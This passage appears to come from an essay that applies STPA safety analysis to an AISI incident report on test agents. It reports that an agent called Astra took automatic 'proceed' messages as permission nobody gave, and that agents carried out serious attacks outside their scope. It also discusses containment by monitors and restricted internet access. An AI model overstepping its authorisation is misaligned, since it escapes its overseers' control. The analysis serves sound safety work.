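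AISI reached the same sort of conclusion in its incident report, though it did not present the report as an STPA. It is restricting what its test agents can reach on the internet, adding monitors that can block actions during a run, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. It writes that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay within bounds. These changes would be just as sensible if the true rate were 4% instead of 15%.

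The September tests contain another loss scenario that an analyst could use without knowing how often it occurs. Astra often asked for permission before it acted. Nobody was there to answer, so the test software sent its standard message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. In STPA terms, the agent got feedback that didn't answer its question, and its process model could then contain an authorisation that nobody had given. Souly and colleagues found that in the ten most provocative scenarios, Astra asked about a specific action in 82% of runs and treated the automatic message as permission in 44%. But a designer who had seen the agent make this mistake once would already have a reason to make the software answer "no" by default.

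The counts help in choosing between remedies. The extra sentence about scope cut the most serious attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, so it is worth adding, but the remaining four show that it can't be the only protection. A list of unsafe control actions would have suggested the sentence but not shown how well it worked. Cutting off internet access would prevent these attacks whatever the error rate, but AISI had allowed it so that the agents could download the tools they needed, and most people who use agents will want theirs to have some outside access.
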